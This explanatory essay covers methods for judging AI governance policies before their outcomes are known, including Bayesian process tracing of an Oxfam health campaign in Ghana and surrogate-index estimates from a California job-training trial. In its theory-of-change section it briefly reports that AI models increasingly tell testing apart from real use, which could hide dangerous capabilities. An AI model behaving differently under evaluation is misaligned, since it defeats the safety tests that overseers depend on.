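# Evaluating AI governance interventions before their outcomes can be observed

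## Why AI policies must be judged early, and what can be measured

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company commitments and funded programmes meant to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Evaluating one of these interventions means finding out whether it changed anything and whether the change did any good. For many of them, it is too early to answer the second question. An intervention meant to prevent a catastrophe in the late 2030s comes up for review long before then, often when it is a year or two old. A legislature, regulator, company board or foundation must then decide whether to continue, expand or stop it, and delaying the decision lets it continue.

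### Four difficulties

A policy's results may take years to appear, and usually nobody knows how many. In *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory*, a 1995 essay on American programmes for poor neighbourhoods, the evaluation scholar Carol Weiss pointed out that evaluators can hardly interpret an indicator without knowing this lag. If nothing has changed after two years, the programme may have failed, or it may have been measured too soon. Good early results can also mislead. Weiss recalls that policy circles hailed a welfare-to-work programme in San Diego as a great success because, after two years, about 6 percent more of its participants than of a control group had jobs. By the five-year follow-up, some of that difference had faded.

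Many of the harms in question are also rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a serious AI accident has a 5 percent chance of happening in any year, and that a good policy would halve this. The chance of two years without an accident is then about 95 percent if the policy works and about 90 percent if it does not. After two such years, someone who initially gave the policy a 50 percent chance of working should raise that to only about 51 percent. Reaching 75 percent on this evidence alone would take about 42 accident-free years. Other harms happen often enough to measure, but nobody records them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds little evidence on how well current risk management works in practice, and attributes this partly to missing incident reporting and monitoring.

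There are also few cases to compare. A medical trial can compare thousands of patients, whereas a rule for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) applies to a handful of companies, usually all at once. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. These policies set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve is a small sample, and the frameworks are not independent cases because the companies watch and copy each other.

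Finally, the technology changes before the study ends. Bengio and colleagues note that AI capabilities improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation takes years to draft and put into effect. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, so a training threshold may no longer identify the models it was meant to cover. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), which concerns organisations' own AI systems, therefore includes a test of whether evidence still applies today.

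The policy itself may also change during an evaluation. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of how American governments make AI policy, gives a federal example. A 2024 memorandum told agencies to notify people when AI was used on them and to let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 dropped both requirements. If an evaluator had planned a three-year study of the notices, the requirement to provide them would have ended in the study's first year.

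### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". AI systems become more capable quickly, but evidence about their risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

A government that has acted faces the same dilemma at the first review, when it could stop too soon and lose a policy that was about to work, or continue too long and entrench one that never will. Even if the reviewer waits, evidence that only the regulated companies hold may never become available. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for early action and public transparency by citing tobacco and oil companies, which misrepresented critical data at important times for policymaking. It expressly does not attribute the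 same motives to AI companies.

Some policies ease this dilemma because they produce evidence as they operate. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures, including safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. If companies comply, a government that requires incident reporting will know more in two years than one that adopted nothing, even if the requirement prevents no incidents.

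### The theory of change

Weiss wrote that "in a sense, all policy is theory," because whoever adopts a policy is betting that if we do A, then B will follow. A theory of change spells out that bet by listing the steps through which an intervention's designers expect it to reach its final result, and the assumptions behind each step. For example, a rule might require companies to test new AI models before release, in the expectation that the tests will reveal dangers, the companies will fix them, and fewer accidents will follow.

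The completed tests are an *output*, something the intervention directly produces. When a company repairs a model or delays its release because of a test, that is an *intermediate outcome*, a change in behaviour or conditions that comes after the outputs and before the final result. Fewer accidents are the *final result*, which evaluators often call the impact. A regulator can report a hundred completed tests in a year even if no company did anything differently. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a short guide for development organisations, warns that agencies use these words inconsistently, so it helps to check what a given evaluation has counted.

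The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the intervention. It matters a great deal here because companies already test their models voluntarily. If a company would have run 80 of those 100 tests anyway, the rule caused only the other 20.

Each arrow in the chain rests on assumptions, and here they are doubtful. The claim that tests find dangers assumes that a model behaves the same under test as in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish the two, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected. The claim that companies fix what they find assumes that a delay won't put them too far behind less careful competitors. The last arrow assumes that harm does not simply move elsewhere. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that companies adapt to rules by shifting risk to places that regulators watch less closely,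 so compliance can rise while harm stays the same or grows. Paz offers no data for this, but it is a specific way the chain could fail, and evaluators can look for it.

Three or four arrows are too few to describe how a policy is meant to work. Weiss listed fifteen small steps for a job-training scheme, which is much simpler than AI regulation, from young people hearing about the course to employers keeping them on. This detail helps an evaluator find which step failed. It also guards against a theory so vague that any data would fit it. Weiss considered this a real danger and wanted a programme's theory to include what is *not* assumed as well as what is.

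Occasionally, an early measure is nearly as good as a late one. Evaluators of programmes that help people stop smoking count how many quit and do not go on to measure their health, because earlier research has established that quitting reduces disease and death. AI policy has no early measure with such a well-established link to later outcomes. Nobody has shown that a company that finds and fixes more dangers before release goes on to have fewer accidents, and Bengio and colleagues describe performance on pre-release tests as an unreliable guide to real-world risk.

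### Implementation failure and theory failure

If the accidents do not fall, that result alone does not show what went wrong. The idea may have been wrong, or the policy may have been poorly carried out, too weak or measured too crudely. The evaluation theorist Huey-Tsyh Chen observed that, for this reason, a bare finding of failure can mislead even more than a bare finding of success.

Funnell and Rogers, in *The Essence of Program Theory*, explain the main distinction with an imaginary policy of giving people an apple a day. If health does not improve, perhaps apples do nothing for health. Or perhaps the apples arrived unripe and nobody ate them. In an *implementation failure* nobody carried out the intervention as designed, so its theory never had a test. In a *theory failure* people did carry it out as designed and the expected effect did not follow. Collins, in *Program theory*, turns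 the apple example into a table that reads the type of failure from the steps that did and did not occur. The same can be done for the testing rule:

| Tests run? | Dangers found? | Dangers fixed? | Accidents fall? | Likely reading | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No | Implementation failure | Enforce or fund the rule before judging it |
| Yes | No | No | No | Theory failure: the tests miss the dangers | Improve the tests or replace them |
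| Yes | Yes | No | No | Theory failure: findings do not lead to repairs | Add a duty to repair, or a power to block release |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Theory failure at the last step, or too early to tell | Look for harms outside the tests' reach |
| No | No | No | Yes | Something else reduced the accidents | Give the rule no credit |

The two failures call for nearly opposite decisions. An implementation failure leaves the case for the policy unchanged, and the remedy is more staff, money or enforcement. After a theory failure, more enforcement won't help because the policy itself does not work. A reviewer who confuses the two will abandon untried ideas or spend heavily on ones that have already failed.

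Implementation failure is worth checking for first, because it seems to be common in AI policy. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of public records that could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements. The true figure could be higher, since some agencies may have complied without a public record. Even so, anyone who judged the theory behind those requirements by their results would often have been judging a policy that had not been carried out.

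In one row of the table, tests run and find nothing. The models may be safe, or the tests may be poor. An evaluator can't tell which from that row alone and needs further evidence, such as whether the same tests catch a danger planted on purpose.

At a review after two years, the column for accidents is usually blank or, given the arithmetic above, close to useless, so the reviewer has only the earlier columns. These can show that a chain has already broken. For example, a rule will not reduce accidents through testing if no one runs the tests. But even if the early steps have worked, the later ones may still fail, so early evidence is better for detecting failure than for confirming success.

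### Contribution and size

An evaluator can make two kinds of claims about a policy that seems to be working. A *contribution claim* states precisely that the policy helped cause a particular change, and explains how. For example, an evaluator might claim that a testing rule contributed to a company's decision to delay a model because a required test revealed a flaw the company had not known about. The second kind of claim quantifies the effect, such as that the rule reduced serious accidents by 30 percent.

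A contribution claim allows for other causes. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines contribution as the part an intervention plays, together with other interventions, in bringing about a result. Such a claim still involves a counterfactual, such as whether the company would have found the flaw anyway, but an evaluator can often settle that from the records of one case. Measuring how many accidents the rule prevented requires much more, because the evaluator must estimate how many would have happened without it. The dependable way to do that is to observe a similar group that the rule did not affect.

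The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, recommends that evaluators consider experiments first. It adds that methods based on a theory of change are not meant to quantify an effect precisely. The guidance covers the government's own use of AI, where a department can often choose at random which officials get a new tool first. A parliament cannot easily randomize who is subject to a law that covers only five companies.

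Most early evaluations of AI governance will end in contribution claims, which limits what they can justify. Good evidence that a cheap reporting rule contributes something useful may be reason enough to keep it, but the same kind of evidence will not show whether an expensive rule is worth its price or which of two rules should get the next million pounds.

### Judging the preconditions of protection

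In 2026 Gaikwad and colleagues proposed a way to judge policies before they have any outcomes. Their title borrows two terms from the economist Amartya Sen, *niti* for formal rules and institutions and *nyaya* for what those institutions actually deliver to people. Nobody can observe *nyaya* while a policy is still forming, so they examine whether the preconditions for it exist. These are recognition (whether the policy names the harm and the people affected), tracking (whether anyone records what happens to them) and recourse (whether a person can complain and someone with authority can correct the error).

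A study applied this approach to North Carolina, drawing on interviews with nine members of the state's AI council and 49 documents from 19 states. Requirements to inventory the state's own AI systems and monitor their use are in effect. The state also directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right, so people who receive no notice cannot use it to demand one. Ways to challenge or correct an AI-assisted decision exist only as recommendations. Despite these gaps, North Carolina would have scored highly on an ordinary count of AI policies.

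This method closely examines the first links in a theory of change. It checks for outputs, such as a complaints procedure, but not for intermediate outcomes, such as people using that procedure and getting errors corrected. Gaikwad and colleagues accept this limit. They did not interview residents, and they leave it to further research to establish whether particular systems protected or harmed anyone. They also concede that an agency's duty can protect people who have no right to enforce it, and that general rights of appeal may already help. A missing precondition is therefore a reason for concern, but it does not prove that people are unprotected.

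The visible steps may also do harm. Inventories and a published plan may win public trust and persuade legislators that they have dealt with AI before anyone has a right they can exercise, a risk Gaikwad and colleagues call "legitimacy before protection." They have not shown that this happens, but they have said in advance what would count as evidence. North Carolina's plan promises a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and disclosure of AI use in benefits decisions by March 2027. If the state is simply proceeding in stages, the mechanism should specify who receives a complaint and what that office can do about it. If officials instead cite their dashboards as proof of protection, or as a reason to wait, that would support the concern.

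Few evaluations of AI policy make dated predictions like these, and two other tools make such predictions more useful. Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps between cause and result, so it suits a policy with no comparison group. Leading indicators are early measurements that evaluators expect to predict a later result. Reviewers can track them before that result is known, but their usefulness depends on how well they predict it.

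## Process tracing: a health campaign in Ghana

In process tracing, an investigator lists the steps by which a suspected cause would have led to an outcome, along with rival explanations, and then looks for evidence that only one of the explanations predicts. Detectives and doctors reason this way, and historians and political scientists have long done the same when studying events such as the outbreak of the First World War. Evaluators adopted the method much later. In *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, Befani (2021) writes that the first use she knows of in development evaluation involved the charity Oxfam and a campaign for free health care in Ghana.

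### The campaign and its critics

Ghana already had a National Health Insurance Scheme, funded mostly by value-added tax. On 9 March 2011, three Ghanaian organisations and Oxfam launched *Achieving a Shared Goal* (Apoya and Marriott 2011), a report that called the scheme unfair and inefficient. It argued that care should be free at the point of delivery and funded by general revenues and aid, and it estimated that the scheme covered only 18 percent of the population. Eight days later, the head of the National Health Insurance Authority rejected the report's statements as "unsubstantiated and grossly inaccurate" in *NHIA Position On OXFAM/ISODEC Report* (Mensah 2011). Oxfam (2011) published a defence of the estimate the following week.

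In early 2013 the government changed its position. Sylvester Anemena, the chief director of the health ministry, led Ghana's delegation to a ministerial conference in Geneva. According to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, he told the conference that the campaign's 18 percent figure had been "very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". The government now estimated coverage at 34 percent, down from 67 percent but still almost double the campaign's figure.

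By then Oxfam's evaluation was under way. *Effectiveness Review* (Stedman-Bryce, 2013) used process tracing to assess the campaign in January 2013, and Oxfam published the results that December. *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) later reworked the case to demonstrate a more formal method called *contribution tracing*. Evaluators state a contribution claim precisely, decide what evidence would support or undermine it, and use probabilities to express how far the evidence should change their confidence. They use a symbolic "contribution trial" to help weigh the claim.

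### The claims and the evidence

Melanie Punton and Katharina Welle used the same campaign to teach the method in the Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015). They split the campaign's theory of change into five steps, each with someone doing something:

1. Civil society organisations carry out coordinated advocacy for free care.
2. The public becomes aware of the limits of the existing scheme.
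3. The public demands free care from government actors.
4. Those government actors increasingly support it, because they want public support.
5. The government amends its policies.

They then worked through evidence for two claims. One concerns the first step, and the other concerns the change in the coverage figures.

| Contribution claim | Rival explanations | Evidence | Their reading |
|---|---|---|---|
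| The campaign made its member organisations better able to plan and work together | They already worked together, or another campaign brought them together | Members heard and questioned the authors of a report on the insurance scheme; advocacy increased after the campaign's own report; there had been little coordinated advocacy before it | Reasonable confidence |
| The insurance authority changed how it counted active members because of pressure from the campaign | The authority was changing its method anyway | The delegation's admission in Geneva | High confidence |

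These readings illustrate the method and are not Oxfam's own findings. The reading on coordination looks generous. If there was little joint advocacy before the report, that rules out the rival explanation that the members were already working together. Another campaign could still have brought them together in 2011. Punton and Welle list the absence of other health campaigns as something an evaluator should check, but they don't report a result.

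The evidence on the coverage figures is stronger because officials had strong reasons not to provide it. They had spent two years attacking the campaign's data and probably would not have credited the campaign in public if it had made no difference. But Anemena spoke for the health ministry, not the authority that did the counting, and an official at an international conference may want to appear open to civil society. Dated records from inside the authority would help by showing when its staff began work on the new method. If they began before March 2011, the report could not have prompted them.

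Being certain of both claims would still not establish the whole theory. Every step has to happen, so the Centre for Development Impact treats the case for the theory as only as strong as the case for its weakest step. Its example includes no tests of whether the public learned about the scheme's limits or demanded free care. The corrected coverage figure is not itself one of the five steps, and a government can count its insured citizens properly while still charging them.

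### Four tests and two probabilities

Process tracers sort evidence into four kinds of test, according to how likely the evidence is to appear if the claim is true and how likely it is to appear if the claim is false.

A true claim should almost always pass a *hoop test*, so failing one seriously weakens the claim. Passing helps only a little because false claims often pass too. The lack of coordinated advocacy before the campaign's report is an example of hoop-test evidence. *Smoking-gun* evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false, so finding it strongly supports the claim. Not finding it weakens the claim only a little because many true claims leave no such evidence. Punton and Welle classify the Geneva admission as smoking-gun evidence. Passing a *doubly decisive* test strongly supports a claim, and failing one seriously weakens it. A *straw in the wind* is weak evidence either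 way.

Bayes' rule turns the two probabilities into a change of belief. If C is the claim and E the evidence, then:

P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ [P(C) × P(E | C) + P(not C) × P(E | not C)]

P(C) is the *prior*, the evaluator's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence. P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if the claim is false. P(C | E) is the *posterior*, how confident the evaluator should be after seeing the evidence. The numerator is the probability that the claim is true and the evidence appears, and the denominator is the probability that the evidence appears whether or not the claim is true.

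A prior of 0.5 is like having 200 claims, of which 100 are true and 100 false. If true claims pass a hoop test with probability 0.95 and false claims with probability 0.60, then 95 true claims and 60 false ones pass. A pass therefore raises belief in a claim from 0.50 to 95 in 155, or 0.61. Only 5 true claims fail, against 40 false ones, so a failure lowers belief to 5 in 45, or 0.11.

Suppose a smoking-gun test has a 0.30 probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true and 0.02 if it is false. Among 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the evidence appears for 30 true claims and 2 false ones, so finding it raises belief to 30 in 32, or 0.94. It is missing for 70 true claims and 98 false ones, so not finding it lowers belief only to 70 in 168, or 0.42. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and every row starts from a prior of 0.5.

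| Test | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Belief if evidence appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |

The test names are only rough labels. *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating* (Befani, 2020) gives an example about whether one organisation influenced another's strategy. It classes the sharing of confidential drafts as a straw in the wind, with a probability of 0.70 if the influence happened and 0.15 if it didn't. For a hoop test in the same example, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.50. From a prior of 0.5, finding the "straw" raises belief to 0.82, while passing the hoop test raises it only to 0.66. How much a finding changes belief from a given prior depends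 on the ratio between the two probabilities, which statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*.

Evaluators can also be too quick to use the strongest label. CARE International's *Piloting the Contribution Tracing approach for impact evaluation*, which covers another Ghanaian project, describes a recorded interview as doubly decisive. An interview can strongly support a claim, but the label also requires that the absence of the interview would almost disprove the claim. People may have many reasons for not giving a helpful interview even if the claim is true.

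### Combining several pieces of evidence

Evaluators usually have more than one piece of evidence. The simplest way to combine them is to convert the starting probability to odds and multiply by each likelihood ratio in turn. The hoop test above has a ratio of about 1.6 when passed (0.95 ÷ 0.60), and the smoking gun has a ratio of 15 (0.30 ÷ 0.02). If a single claim with a starting probability of 0.50, or odds of 1 to 1, passed both, its odds would rise to about 24 to 1, a probability of 0.96. Weak evidence can also add up. Five straws like the one in the table would together raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.88.

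This multiplication works only if the pieces of evidence are independent *given the claim*. If we suppose that the claim is true, finding one piece must not change the probability of finding another, and the same must hold if we suppose that the claim is false. Two pieces of evidence for a true claim will usually appear together, which is fine if the truth of the claim is the only reason. But if they share some other source, the second piece repeats some of the information in the first, and multiplying counts that information twice.

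This could easily happen with the Geneva admission. Public Agenda (2013), a Ghanaian newspaper, carried the story on 4 March, and MyJoyOnline ran the same text. An evaluator who counted the two articles as separate smoking guns would multiply 15 by 15 and reach a probability of 0.996. But there was only one report of one speech, so the right figure is still 0.94. The same problem is harder to see in interviews. Ten campaign members may all credit the campaign because someone told them at the same meeting that it had worked.

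When pieces of evidence are linked, Befani suggests defining each observation more broadly, so that each is reasonably independent of the others. An evaluator can also keep the pieces separate and ask how likely the second is, given the first, if the claim is true and if it is false. For the second newspaper article, the two likelihoods are about the same, so it adds nothing.

### Rival explanations and biased sources

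This arithmetic doesn't help if the evaluator has left out the true explanation. It is good practice to gather rival explanations from several sources, starting with the programme's own theory, which its managers may interpret differently. Other people involved will have their own explanations, and journalists may too. Evaluators can find more in research on similar programmes and in a standard list of things that can mislead any evaluation, such as an election or recession during the programme, a change in how the outcome is measured, or another programme with the same aim.

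Evaluators then need to examine rival explanations as thoroughly as the favoured one. They often spend far more time on the programme's theory than on the alternatives, and so find more evidence for it. Evidence that fits a claim can even count against it if it fits a rival better.

*Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation* (Beach and Raimondo, 2025) describes a World Bank evaluation that faced a serious rival explanation. Evaluators examined whether the Bank's diagnostic report had influenced reforms in an unnamed middle-income country, and built a timeline of speeches, protests, reports and decisions. The Bank's ideas could have shaped the reforms, but so could those of a domestic think tank that had reached similar conclusions. A match between the Bank's report and the country's new policy would therefore be weak evidence of the Bank's influence. An evaluator would have to look for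 something that only the Bank's report contained, or for a record of who had read which report.

Sources need similar scrutiny. Programme managers usually want their programme to look successful, and may play down what their predecessors achieved. Officials may praise or criticise a policy according to their party. Bias can also arise without a motive, when a witness saw only part of what happened or an office kept only some of its records. When expected evidence is missing, *Qualitative Methods*, a guide to policy evaluation, advises evaluators to ask whether they saw the full record and whether their sources were hiding something. In Ghana, Oxfam both belonged to the campaign and published the review. The review may still be right, but Oxfam's involvement is a reason to give more weight to an admission from the campaign's opponents than to praise from its members.

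### Objections to the method

The most obvious complaint is that evaluators invent the probabilities. Nobody has a record of how often ministries credit campaigns that did not influence them, so the 0.02 above is a judgement. Befani recommends ranges for evaluators who are uncomfortable with exact figures. For example, if the probability of the evidence is 0.85 to 0.95 when the claim is true and 0.01 to 0.05 when it is false, a prior of 0.5 becomes a posterior between 0.94 and 0.99. Evaluators can also use established procedures for obtaining estimates from experts, some of which keep the experts apart while others let them discuss their answers.

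The main defence of stating a number is that others can challenge it. Someone who thinks 0.02 is too low can give a reason and see how much the answer changes. The prior should be open to the same challenge. A prior of 0.5 is optimistic, not neutral, if most advocacy campaigns fail to influence governments. With a prior of 0.2, the smoking gun in the table raises belief to 0.79 instead of 0.94.

Befani also argues that people change their minds too little when they don't use Bayes' rule. She cites an experiment with two bags, one holding 700 red and 300 blue balls and the other the reverse. Participants chose a bag without knowing which it was, then drew a ball twelve times, putting it back each time. Those who drew eight red and four blue balls put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 0.7 on average, when the correct answer is 0.97. This is good evidence that people combine probabilities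 badly, and Bayes' rule corrects that mistake. However, the probabilities in the experiment were set by the contents of the bags. In the Ghana case they are judgements, and Bayes' rule can't correct them if they are wrong.

Those judgements may lean towards the answer that the evaluator or client wants. Befani describes several ways this *confirmation bias* can enter. Evaluators may look harder for smoking guns than for hoop tests that their theory could fail, overlook a rival explanation, or accept a friendly witness too readily. They may also understate how often the evidence appears when the claim is false, which makes finding it look more impressive, and how often it appears when the claim is true, which makes failing to find it look less damaging. She is therefore suspicious of low estimates of either probability when someone has a stake in the claim.

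Setting the tests before collecting the evidence stops evaluators from calling whatever they find a smoking gun, but it isn't always possible. The admission in Geneva came after the January evaluation work, and nobody could have planned for it. Evaluators can also report every claim they tested, so that readers don't see only the successes. Rick Davies, an evaluator who attended a course on the method, asked in a comment on Befani and Stedman-Bryce what happens to the claims that turn out to be unsupported.

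Overlooking a rival explanation can distort the estimate of how probable the evidence would be if the claim were false, because that probability depends on every other explanation, including any the evaluator has missed. Suppose the insurance authority had been revising its figures anyway, and the ministry credited the campaign out of courtesy. The Geneva statement might then have a probability of 0.20, ten times the figure used above. If this explanation accounts for half of the prior probability that the claim is false, belief in the claim after the statement is 0.73 instead of 0.94. A wider search for rivals reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it, so evaluators should never claim complete certainty.

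The posterior also does not measure the size of an effect. A 94 percent probability that the campaign contributed to the revised figures does not mean that it was responsible for 94 percent of the revision. The probability would be the same whether the campaign had brought the change forward by a week or by ten years. *Process tracing with Bayesian updating*, a guide from the London research institute IIED, states that the method cannot estimate an intervention's net effect. Befani and Mayne (2014), in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, describe the aim as shifting from "assessing impact" to "assessing confidence" about impact.

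Findings from one case may not apply to another. Punton and Welle suggest that a causal chain that held in Ghana could help people design a campaign in Malawi, especially if they describe it in general terms, but they would still need to test it there. Beach and Raimondo recommend identifying the conditions that allowed each step to work. In Ghana, these might include a government that cares about its reputation abroad and data that outsiders can check. Success in unusually hostile conditions is a better reason to expect a similar campaign to work elsewhere than success in favorable ones.

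Explicit Bayesian process tracing is promising, but few evaluations have used it, and there is little evidence that it leads to better conclusions than careful process tracing without the numbers. It also takes time to learn. Befani found that people in training workshops tended to confuse hoop tests with smoking guns. Davies worried that readers who cannot follow the calculations have to trust the evaluator, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. A sensible compromise is to do the calculations for the few pieces of evidence that matter most and describe the rest in words.

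### When the final result has not happened

Process tracing normally starts from an outcome that has already occurred, as do all three forms of the method that the Centre for Development Impact describes. In 2013, however, Ghana had not introduced free universal care, so an evaluator could not trace the cause of that reform. The evaluator could still ask whether the campaign had improved coordination or changed the official figures, because those things had happened.

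An evaluator can treat the latest step reached as the outcome and trace the links up to it. Evidence about these links can raise confidence that the intervention has got this far. Confidence in the later links must still come from earlier research or judgement, and the chance that they all hold can be much lower than it seems. If a chain has five links and each has a 90 percent chance of holding once the previous one has held, the whole chain has only a 59 percent chance of holding. Confirming the first two links raises this to 73 percent. For instance, an evaluator of American controls on AI chip exports could trace changes in chip shipments without knowing whether those changes will ever make anyone safer.

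Missing evidence also counts less against a claim early on. Suppose that, if a claim is true, a policy change is almost certain within ten years but has only a 20 percent chance of happening within two. At a ten-year review, the change is a hoop test, so its absence would count heavily against the claim. At a two-year review, its absence is weak evidence. If the change had a 5 percent chance of happening by then even if the claim were false, not finding it would lower confidence in the claim only from 0.50 to 0.46.

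One advantage of evaluating early is that the people who design a policy can decide at the start what evidence each step should leave and require officials to collect it, along with evidence for the rival explanations, whereas historians have to use whatever survives. But officials who know the tests may aim to pass them, so the best evidence is the kind they could produce only by carrying out the policy as intended. Designers may also choose evidence that is easy to count, even if it would look the same whether or not the policy was working.

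In April 2026 Ghana's president, John Mahama, launched Free Primary Health Care, which removes fees at the primary level for all residents, including those outside the insurance scheme. R4D, an international development organisation, says this fulfils one of his election promises. The policy resembles part of what the campaigners had asked for fifteen years earlier, but the evidence from 2013 cannot show that they helped bring it about. To show that, someone would have to trace how Mahama came to make the promise and whether his advisers would have proposed it without the campaign.

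## Early measures in place of late results: job training in California

Process tracing cannot show how large a policy's effect was. An evaluator who needs to know the size before late results are available has to estimate it from leading indicators.

To estimate a policy's effect before the late result is known, an evaluator needs a *surrogate*, an early measurement that can take the place of the late result because the policy affects that result through it. A measurement that only predicts the result is not enough. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but holding the needle in place will not prevent the storm. Economists have a method for combining several surrogates and have tested it on a job training programme whose late results are known.

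### Nine years of results from eighteen months of data

In the late 1980s, the research organisation MDRC ran a randomized trial of Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people entered the programme and 1,040 formed a control group. Researchers later obtained nine years of employment records for both groups. The programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that period.

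Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, asked whether the first six quarters of data would have been enough to find this out. They hid Riverside's late results from themselves. They also took the records of 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, and ignored who had been in the programme there. They then made their estimate in three steps:

1. In the records from the other counties, learn how average employment over nine years depends on people's early employment, earnings and welfare receipt, and on their background.
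2. Use that relationship to predict nine-year employment for everyone in the Riverside trial, in both groups.
3. Average the predictions in each group and subtract.

The prediction in the second step is the *surrogate index*. Here is a small made-up example with a single early measure. Training raises early employment from 40 to 50 percent. Older records show that 70 percent of people who were employed early are employed late, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The predicted late employment rates are:

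- with training: 0.50 × 70% + 0.50 × 40% = 55%
- without training: 0.40 × 70% + 0.60 × 40% = 52%

The predicted effect is 3 percentage points. The shortcut is to multiply the 10-point early effect by the 30-point difference in late employment.

In general, let S be the early measures, X a person's background and Y the late result. The surrogate index is the average late result, in the older records, of people with given values of S and X:

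h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Estimated effect = average of h(S, X) in the treated group − average of h(S, X) in the control group

This second line is enough for a randomized trial. If the treated and control groups differ in background, the averages also need weights to correct for the difference.

The table compares this estimate for Riverside with a simpler one, the difference in average employment between the two groups so far. The true nine-year figure is 6.4 points.

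| Quarters of data | Difference so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the simple difference was nearly twice the nine-year effect, because the programme's early gains later faded. The simple difference took more than 25 quarters to come within two standard errors of the nine-year effect, while the surrogate index was within that range after five quarters. One or two quarters of data were not enough for the index, and with only one it would have made a successful programme look almost useless.

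The index was also more precise. A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone repeated the study. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) reported in an earlier version of the work, *The Surrogate Index*, that the index reduced the standard error by 35 percent, from 1.1 points to 0.7. The 2025 abstract repeats the 35 percent, although the new results show a larger reduction, from 1.2 points to 0.6. A prediction can be more precise than the real outcome because it leaves out the noise from events unrelated to the programme, such as illness or a factory closing, which account for much of what happens to people over nine years.

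### What has to be true

The method depends on three assumptions. W indicates whether a person received the treatment, and P indicates whether the person belongs to the trial or the older records. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the variables after the vertical bar are held fixed.

- **Unconfoundedness:** W ⊥ (S(0), S(1), Y(0), Y(1)) | X, within the trial. S(1) and Y(1) are the results a person would have with the treatment, and S(0) and Y(0) the results without it. People with the same background must be equally likely to be treated whatever these results would be. Random assignment ensures this.
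- **Surrogacy:** W ⊥ Y | S, X, within the trial. Once we know people's early measures and background, knowing whether they were treated must tell us nothing more about their late result. The treatment can therefore affect the late result only through the early measures.
- **Comparability:** P ⊥ Y | S, X. The same early measures and background must go with the same late results in the trial as in the older records.

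Surrogacy is usually the hardest to believe. Suppose the training in the small example also gives people a certificate, which raises late employment by 2 points whether or not they found work early. The true effect is then 5 points, but the index still gives 3. Suppose instead that people who rush into jobs give up courses that would have led to steadier work, and this lowers late employment by 4 points. The training then does harm, with a true effect of −1 point, but the index still gives 3. An evaluator with only the early data could not tell these cases apart.

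The treatment may also raise early employment among people who are no more likely to work later as a result. David McKenzie, in the World Bank's *Using a Surrogate Index to estimate long-term treatment impacts*, gives an example based on his work on wage subsidies for young women in Jordan. Some women would work at 23 with or without a subsidy, and they tend to be working at 30 too. Others work at 23 only because of the subsidy, and may stop when it ends. In the small example, the training puts an extra 10 people in every 100 into early jobs. If those 10 have a 40 percent chance of late employment with or without an early job, the true effect on late employment is zero. McKenzie would trust an index more if it drew on several kinds of measure, including some taken after the treatment had ended.

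Athey and colleagues could test these assumptions because they had the hidden data. With one quarter of early measures, surrogacy failed badly: the programme still seemed to add 5.2 points that the early measures did not explain. With six quarters, the unexplained part was only 0.4 points, well within the range expected from chance. Comparability failed even with six quarters. Nine-year employment was about 1 point lower for people in Riverside than for similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The estimate was still good, probably because the gap was similar in both groups and so cancelled out when one average was subtracted from the other.

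Evaluators normally can't run these tests, because no dataset contains both the treatment and the late result. An evaluator unwilling to assume surrogacy can calculate the range of effects that the data allow. For Riverside after six quarters, the range was −18.6 to +12.4 points, which is too wide to be useful. *A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer way to calculate such ranges.

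### Nine development trials

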